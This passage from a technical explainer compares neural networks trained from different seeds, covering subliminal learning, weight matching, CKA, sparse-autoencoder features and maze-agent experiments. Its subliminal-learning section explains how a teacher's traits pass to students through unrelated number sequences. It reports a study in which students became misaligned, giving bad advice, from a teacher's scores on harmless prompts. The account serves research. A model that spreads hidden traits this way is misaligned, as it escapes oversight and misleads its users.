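Δ · δ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore points at least partly in the direction of the teacher's change, unless that change has no visible effect on the output for the chosen input. This holds whatever the input is about. If the teacher acquired the trait in one gradient step, a small enough step by the student cannot weaken the trait and will usually strengthen it.

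If the student starts differently from the teacher, its outputs respond differently to changes in its weights. Suppose that one adjustable weight w controls a trait output aw and a public output bw, where a and b are fixed. The teacher has a = b = 1, and learning the trait moves its w from 1 to 2. A student with the same a and b copies the teacher's public output by moving w to 2, so its trait output also becomes 2. A student with a = 1 but b = −1 can copy the public output only by moving w to −2, so its trait output becomes −2.

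A student that starts from a relabelled copy of θ₀ would learn the trait just as well, because its outputs match those of an unrelabelled student at the start and after every step. Subliminal learning depends on how a model's outputs respond to changes in its weights, so matching the order of the units makes no difference to it, although it is essential for averaging weights.

Li and colleagues used networks that recognize handwritten digits to test whether a student network needs the same starting weights as its teacher. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits, and the student learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. A student with the teacher's starting weights classified 75.16% of digits correctly, while one with different starting weights scored 9.52%, about chance.

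The proof covers only one step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee a helpful direction once the student has moved away from θ₀. In the digit experiment, Li and colleagues found that the student's steps were noisy but kept a positive component towards the correct digits. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher that has moved further gives a clearer signal at first, but a student may recover a smaller share of the change.

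### How strict the condition is

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student and teacher must share a starting point, because the link between a preference for cats and a pattern of numbers is an accident of one network's internal structure, and a student needs the same structure to recover the preference. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) disputes this for digit networks, finding that starting weights need not match closely as long as the layers that produce the outputs are compatible. The same is true of the example with two outputs, where a student with the teacher's a and b reaches w = 2 from any starting value of w.

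Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the broadest test with language models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used small models whose initial weights and data order were known. They trained students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal, then compared these students with control students. The table gives the share of students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and those students' median gain in the probability of naming it.

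| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared start, but it is much weaker without one. In the proof, the shared start is the pretrained model, so two models that share only their random initial weights do not meet the condition. In pairs of OLMo models, sharing initial weights gave no clear advantage over sharing pretraining data. Swapping the roles of teacher and student could also greatly change the amount of transfer, even though the distance between the two models stayed the same, so closeness cannot be the whole explanation.

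Results from larger models are mostly consistent with this. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one seed. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found no transfer of a letter-counting skill from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student, which scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

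*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the gap. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to make it express a trait. Across ten traits, such vectors improved a model's predictions of text most reliably when the same model had written the text. This suggests that part of what the student learns is specific to the teacher's internal representation.

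Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for identical models when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, rather than from finished text. But those probabilities cover animal names even when the text contains none. In one version of the experiment, excluding the animal names greatly reduced transfer between copies of the same model and almost eliminated it from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

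The trait can also be harmful. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teacher models to give bad advice, then had them supervise students on harmless prompts. The students, which started from the same model as their teachers, became misaligned even when they wrote all the training text themselves and the teacher only scored it.

### Similar seeds that diverge after fine-tuning

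Pretraining can also leave differences that appear only when a network learns something new. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the networks had to learn the map from the statements.

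They then fine-tuned every network to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test examples mixed the two groups, and an answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

The networks' pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Most networks did well on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning, with a median accuracy of 89%, so that measure did not reveal the difference either. Of the 27 networks with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 that generalized best. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually had much less effect than changing the pretraining seed. The initial weights and the data order both mattered, because a good combination stopped being reliably good when Yang and Park replaced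 either one.

Small differences in the pretrained networks' outputs might have explained the result. Yang and Park tested this by training two poor networks to copy a good one. Copying its outputs brought their predictions closer to the good network's, but their accuracy on the mixed test after fine-tuning stayed at about 7%. Copying its internal representation of the cities raised that accuracy to 28% and 27%.

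This is good evidence that the representation matters. However, the method also kept pulling the networks towards the good representation during fine-tuning, so the result does not show that changing the starting point alone would have been enough. Yang and Park also found no measurement that reliably identified the good pretrained networks in advance.

They repeated part of the experiment with Pythia-160M, using ten pretraining seeds. The fine-tuning data stated separate facts, such as a person's city and that city's country, and the test required combining them. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds. Copying a deep-layer representation from a strong seed raised the weakest seed's accuracy from 22% to 40%. Keeping the weakest seed's representation at that layer close to its own original raised accuracy only to 26%. Copying an early-layer representation gave no extra benefit.

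Whether a difference between two networks matters depends on which inputs they will receive and what will be done to them later. If no one will modify the networks, the difference doesn't matter as long as their outputs agree on every input they will receive. If a developer plans to fine-tune them, their outputs must also agree after fine-tuning. This is guaranteed when the networks differ only by a relabelling of hidden units, but not when they merely have equal test scores.

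## How should each kind of difference be measured?

Suppose that two simple maze agents score every object they see and walk to the one with the highest score. They see each object as its brightness in the red, green and blue channels, written r, g and b, and each value is either 0 or 1. In training, goals are always yellow (r = g = 1) and should score +1, while traps are always blue (b = 1) and should score −1. Each agent has two ReLU units:

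Agent R: h₁ = ReLU(r), h₂ = ReLU(b), score = h₁ − h₂

Agent G: h₁ = ReLU(b), h₂ = ReLU(g), score = h₂ − h₁

Agents R and G both score every training object correctly, but they differ in two ways. The blue detector is unit 2 in Agent R and unit 1 in Agent G, which is only a relabelling. Agent R also recognizes the goal by its red channel and Agent G by its green channel, so they will behave differently when the two channels conflict.

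### Match the units and add a control

Comparing the weight distance and the loss barrier before and after matching the units shows how much of the difference is relabelling. The procedure also needs a control pair, consisting of one network and a copy of it with the units in random order. These two networks differ only by a relabelling, so matching should bring both values to zero.

| Pair | Distance | Distance after matching | Barrier | Barrier after matching |
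|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent R and its reordered copy | 3.46 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent R and Agent G | 3.46 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two pairs look identical before matching. Matching eliminates the barrier in both, but a distance of 1.41 remains between Agent R and Agent G because they read different channels.

The control matters because the search for a good order can fail even when one exists, as Entezari and colleagues found for deep networks. Success on the control doesn't prove that the search is reliable, since an exact copy is the easiest case. Adding noise to the copy's weights makes the control harder to pass.

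In real networks, a large remaining distance does not necessarily mean that the networks behave differently. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured both quantities for pairs of networks trained from different seeds. The table gives averages over five trials, with the barrier measured at the midpoint between the two networks.

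| Network and data | Distance | Distance after matching | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 0.04 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 0.17 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 121.9 | 100.0 | −0.18 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | −0.03 |

Matching shortened the distance between the networks by only 7% to 20%, yet the barriers were small or absent. Ito and colleagues explain this by splitting each layer's weights into directions of different strength. Networks from different seeds have nearly the same set of strengths, and matching mainly lines up the strongest directions, which affect the output most. Much of the remaining distance lies in weaker directions.

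The results should also include the barrier before matching, because a low barrier after matching is evidence of relabelling only if the barrier was high before. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that widening networks improved the performance of their average until it performed as well as the original networks, without any reordering.

It also helps to plot the loss along the whole line. The barrier is a maximum over points that include the two ends, where the value is zero, so it cannot be negative. *Git Re-Basin* describes a case where some points on the line had a lower loss than either network, which the barrier could not show. The table contains negative values only because Ito and colleagues measured just the midpoint.

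### Comparing how layers respond to inputs

Researchers can also compare how two layers respond to the same inputs. A popular measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, record the layer's responses in a table with one row per input and one column per hidden unit, then subtract each column's average. If the resulting tables are X and Y, then:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two layers arrange the inputs in the same pattern and 0 if their responses are uncorrelated.

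CKA doesn't require matching units. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) explains that it ignores the order of the units, any rotation of the layer's responses, and any scaling that applies equally to every unit. But these differ from the changes that preserve a ReLU network's function. Rescaling a single unit and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate leaves every output unchanged but usually alters CKA. Conversely, *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) points out that rotating a layer's responses leaves CKA at 1 even if the later layers can no longer use them.

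CKA also depends on the inputs used to measure it. On the yellow goals and blue traps from training, the CKA between Agent R and Agent G is 1. On a set of one yellow, one blue, one red and one green object, it falls to 0.52, because the agents respond differently to red and green.

A high CKA can be meaningless when there are few inputs. With only two inputs, CKA is 1 for any two layers as long as each layer responds differently to the two inputs, so the agents' perfect score on goals and traps was guaranteed. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns more generally that CKA is sensitive to the ratio of features to samples and can be high even when the representations are not similar.

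### Do similarity measures track behaviour off-distribution?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared CKA with orthogonal Procrustes distance and PWCCA. Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of responses to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. PWCCA finds combinations of units in the two layers that are strongly correlated, and gives more weight to those that account for more of one layer's activity.

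They first deleted parts of a BERT layer's responses, starting with the directions in which the responses varied least. The CKA distance between the original and altered layers did not exceed the distance between two seeds until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, a simple classifier that used the layer to judge whether film reviews were positive had dropped from 80% accuracy to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. PWCCA, by contrast, was too sensitive to the seed. The PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models from different seeds was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

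The researchers then tested whether the measures could predict differences in off-distribution accuracy between seeds. They took the most accurate model in each set as a reference, measured how far every other model's responses were from the reference model's, and compared these distances with the differences in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over layers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

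| Models | Off-distribution test | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 BERT models, fine-tuning seed varied | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 100 smaller BERT models, pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| The same 100 smaller models | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 100 ResNet-14 image classifiers | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | not available |

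The measures predicted HANS scores even though they were computed only from responses to ordinary sentences. But these models, from McCoy and colleagues, all started from the same pretrained weights, and weight distance also predicted their HANS scores. For models trained from separate starts, the correlations were weak or close to zero. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in those tests, or that two sources of variation at once are harder to handle.

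Networks can have similar responses but behave differently, or behave similarly with different responses. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows this mathematically for two-layer linear networks and in simulations of nonlinear ones. It also finds that networks which tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom in how they represent a task, so representations may be more informative about such networks. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), language models trained to have low CKA with each other still produced very similar outputs. Moving the response to a single input in one of two identical sets of responses can bring CKA almost to zero without making the classes any harder to separate, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023).

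Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's responses. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other through a small trained layer. If the combination performs well, the two networks count as similar. However, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) cites experiments in which networks that relied on different visual cues passed this test.

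Their remedy is to train the joining layer on artificial images. They make each image by adjusting random noise until the front network responds to it almost as it does to a real image. If the front network does not use a cue, the artificial images need not contain it, and an end network that relies on the cue will respond differently to them. The corrected test gave lower and more plausible similarity for networks built to use different cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective standard for plausibility and relied on what one would expect of such networks.

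Any of these measures should be tested on a known difference before it is used to compare seeds. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) included such a test for 24 measures in their *ReSi* benchmark. They trained groups of five models on data with an artificial shortcut that revealed the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance, depending on the group. They compared the models' responses to test inputs with random shortcuts. A good measure should rate models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups.

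### Why sparse-autoencoder features disagree

Another way to compare networks is to list the features inside each one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to describe a layer's activity as the sum of a few features from a long list. Each feature is a direction in the layer's activity, and researchers can often label it, for example as "percent signs after numbers". But the SAE's training also uses a random seed, which can affect the features it finds.

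Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same layer of the same language model, with the same text in the same order, and varied only the initial weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features still had a clear interpretation.

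The matching had already removed differences in order, so reordering cannot explain why the SAEs differ. The disagreement seems to arise partly because SAEs use different axes for the same space. If a layer's activity varies within a plane, many pairs of directions can describe it, just as a pair of linear units can be replaced by their sum and difference.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this with 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable features of different SAEs spanned much the same space even though the individual directions differed. Removing unstable features also damaged the model's next-word predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers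 removed four times as many unstable features.

Comparing two networks through their SAEs therefore requires a baseline from two SAEs trained on the same network. If SAEs for Agent R and Agent G shared 35% of their features, this would be little evidence that the agents differ if two SAEs for Agent R shared only 42%. The SAEs must also have independent initial weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in one public collection had used the same seed, which may explain why features from neighbouring layers matched so well. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one SAE design to shared initial weights.

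Two independently trained networks have no common set of directions, so cosine similarity between their features is not meaningful. It is better to check whether the features are active on the same inputs.

### Measure preference and competence separately

To find out which channel an agent relies on, start with the yellow goal and change one channel at a time:

| Object | Score from Agent R | Score from Agent G |
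|---|---|---|
| Yellow (training goal) | +1 | +1 |
| Green (red channel removed) | 0 | +1 |
| Red (green channel removed) | +1 | 0 |
| Blue (training trap) | −1 | −1 |

Each removal affects only one agent. The disambiguating test then puts a red and a green object in the same maze, where Agent R goes to the red one and Agent G to the green one. Changing several things at once would allow other explanations of the result. If the red object were also larger, for instance, Agent R might be choosing it for its size.

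A real agent also takes wrong turns, so the test needs many mazes, with the objects' positions balanced. For each episode, the experimenter should record which object the agent reached first, if either, and how many steps it took. The step count distinguishes an agent that walks straight to the red object from one that reaches it by wandering. The episode should end when the agent reaches either object, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek arranged. Their invisible-object test provides a baseline for accidental contact with the wrong object.

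The average number of steps can be misleading, though. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention agents that solved more than half of the mazes easily but got stuck in the rest. Such an agent can average 200 steps with a median of 4. The researchers rarely saw this, but it is a reason to keep the result of every episode.

A mean over seeds can hide differences between agents. Suppose that twenty agents are trained from different seeds, and ten choose the red object 80% of the time while the other ten choose it 20% of the time. The mean is 50%, with a standard error of about 7 points. Twenty agents without any preference would also average 50%. A reader who saw only the mean could conclude that the agents were indifferent to colour in both cases, even though every agent in the first set has a preference. Plotting one point per seed, with preference on one axis and competence on the other, shows the difference.

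### Check the explanation by intervening inside the network

An agent that relies on the red channel would go to the red object, but going there doesn't prove that the agent relies on that channel. To test this further, one can change the suspected feature inside the network and see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

In Agent R, holding the red unit at zero gives red and green objects the same score, so the preference should disappear. A stronger test swaps the unit's values for the red and green objects. The agent should then walk to the green object. If it still walks to the red one, something other than the red unit must be guiding it.

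In larger networks, researchers can measure causal effects by intervening on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Gerasimov and colleagues removed selected features from the reconstruction of a layer, put the result back into the language model, and measured how much its predictions changed. Causal results can also be more reproducible than the features. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained three SAEs on each of several networks that solve physics equations. The features agreed poorly between SAEs, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35, but networks trained from different seeds gave similar values on a causal measure of how localized the effects were.

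An intervention can also push a network into a state it never normally reaches. If the agent then wanders aimlessly, it has lost its competence, and we learn little about its preference. One control is to change the activations by the same amount along a random direction. Other parts of the network may also carry the same information and compensate for the change, so a feature can matter even if removing it has no visible effect.

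For Agent R and Agent G, each measure gives a different part of the answer:

| Measure | What it ignores | What it detects | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance after matching | Order of units | Any other change in the weights, including the change of channel | Rescaling and weak directions add distance without affecting behaviour |
| Barrier after matching | Order of units and differences that do not raise the loss along the line | Weights that cannot be averaged | It is zero for these agents, although they prefer different objects |
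| CKA | Order of units, rotation and uniform scaling | Different patterns of response to the chosen inputs | It is 1 on the training objects and can be high by chance with few inputs |
| Shared SAE features | Order of features | Features that appear in both networks | Different SAE seeds can make identical networks look different |
| Disambiguating test | Everything inside the network | Opposite choices between red and green | Poor navigation or an uncontrolled feature can look like a preference |
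| Internal intervention | Features that were left unchanged | Whether the red unit guides Agent R's choice | Damage to the network or compensation by other parts |

### How many seeds are enough?

If an outcome occurs in a proportion p of training runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the number of runs must be at least:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

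| Share of runs with the outcome | Seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 |

Five seeds are usually enough to reveal an even split between the red and green channels. Detecting an outlier as rare as the one Ramanauskas and Şimşek found among 512 agents would take about 1,500 seeds.

The same formula shows that identical results from a few seeds rule out only fairly common alternatives. If none of ten seeds shows an outcome, its true rate could be as high as 26%, because (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ is about 0.05. The limit is 45% for five seeds and 3% for a hundred. For a larger number of seeds, n, it is roughly 3/n.

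These calculations assume independent runs. Fine-tuning a hundred models from one pretrained network gives a hundred samples of fine-tuning but only one of pretraining.

### Separate differences between seeds from sampling noise

Two agents with the same true preference will rarely get exactly the same score. If an agent chooses red in a proportion q of m test episodes, chance alone gives its score a variance of about q(1 − q)/m. Subtracting the average of this noise from the variance between agents gives an estimate of the true variance:

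σ² = variance of scores between seeds − average of q(1 − q)/(m − 1)

The m − 1 corrects for estimating q from the same episodes. Suppose that the agents' scores are all near 50% and have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. With 100 episodes per agent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the true standard deviation is √(36 − 25), or about 3.3 points. This version assumes that each agent gets its own random mazes. If they all face the same mazes, the right formula is the one Jordan derived for shared test sets.

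Jordan fine-tuned a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases. The correction reduced the standard deviation of test error from 0.80 to 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger. Most of the smaller model's variation was therefore noise, while most of the larger model's was real.

When agents trained from different seeds behave very differently, running more episodes with the same agents adds little information. With 10,000 test episodes in total, testing 100 agents 100 times each would reveal far more about a split between seeds than testing ten agents 1,000 times each, if training the extra agents is feasible.

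### Vary initial weights and data order independently

An experimenter can find out which source of randomness matters by using separate seeds for the initial weights, the order of the data, the generated mazes and the agent's random moves.

Changing one source while holding the others fixed is not enough, as this invented example shows. It gives the percentage of episodes in which an agent chooses red:

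| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Initial weights 2 | 20% | 80% |

The average is 50% in every row and every column, so only the combination of initial weights and data order matters. A researcher who used only data order 1 would wrongly conclude that the initial weights decide the preference, and one who used only initial weights 1 would wrongly conclude that the data order does.

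Such effects may help explain why earlier studies disagree. Jordan reviews two that found initial weights more important than data order and one that found the reverse. A fourth found that changing a single bit of one initial weight produced as much variation as changing everything.

The better design is to train a network for every combination of seeds. Ding and colleagues did this for two stages of training, with ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds for each pretrained model. In a table with one source's seeds as rows and the other's as columns, differences between the row averages show the effect of the first source, and differences between the column averages show the effect of the second. The remaining variation comes from effects specific to particular combinations, sampling noise and hardware that does not repeat its arithmetic exactly. Training some combinations twice measures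 the hardware's contribution.

### When only one training run is affordable

Training a large model many times is usually too expensive. A single run can show that an outcome is possible, but if the outcome does not appear, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is 95%. Claims from a single run should therefore be limited to the model it produced. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold after retraining from another seed.

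Several cheaper experiments can still help:

- Repeat only the last stage. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model from 29 seeds shows how much that stage can vary, but it can't reveal choices that pretraining has already settled.
- Train many small models with the same data and method. They may reveal a split that is worth looking for in the large model, though its frequency may be different there.
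- Use collections that already exist. The ReSi benchmark, for instance, draws on 25 publicly available BERT models pretrained from different seeds.
- Look for a symmetry. If the symmetry argument for equally predictive features applies to red and green, one agent that prefers red is enough to show that a preference for green was equally probable.

Sampling noise can sometimes be estimated from one run too. Jordan shows that the standard deviation of a two-class classifier's test error between runs is about √(e/(2n)) if training is stable and the test data resemble the training data. Here e is the error rate and n is the number of test examples. With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, so two models from single runs could differ by 2 points even if neither training method is better. The formula does not apply to off-distribution tests,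 where real differences between seeds can be much larger.

### Conflicts that nobody has thought of

A disambiguating test can only separate features that its designer thought to vary independently. In the maze study by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the role of the colour channels became apparent only when they replaced the red line with a green one. Testing a hundred more seeds with the red line alone would have made their results more precise without revealing that role.

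Researchers can find a conflict without specifying it in advance. One way is to run networks from many seeds on a large, varied set of inputs and examine the inputs on which the networks disagree. Another is to test every possible pair of objects, as Brown and Young did, which can expose preferences that nobody predicted. The artificial images used in model stitching can also help, because if a network responds to a meaningless pattern as it does to a photograph, comparing the two shows what the network ignores.

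Comparing networks trained from different seeds can't reveal an error they all share. If every seed leads to the same proxy goal, the networks will agree on every input, including those where they are all wrong. Someone would find the error only if they happened to test an input that reveals it and knew the right answer.
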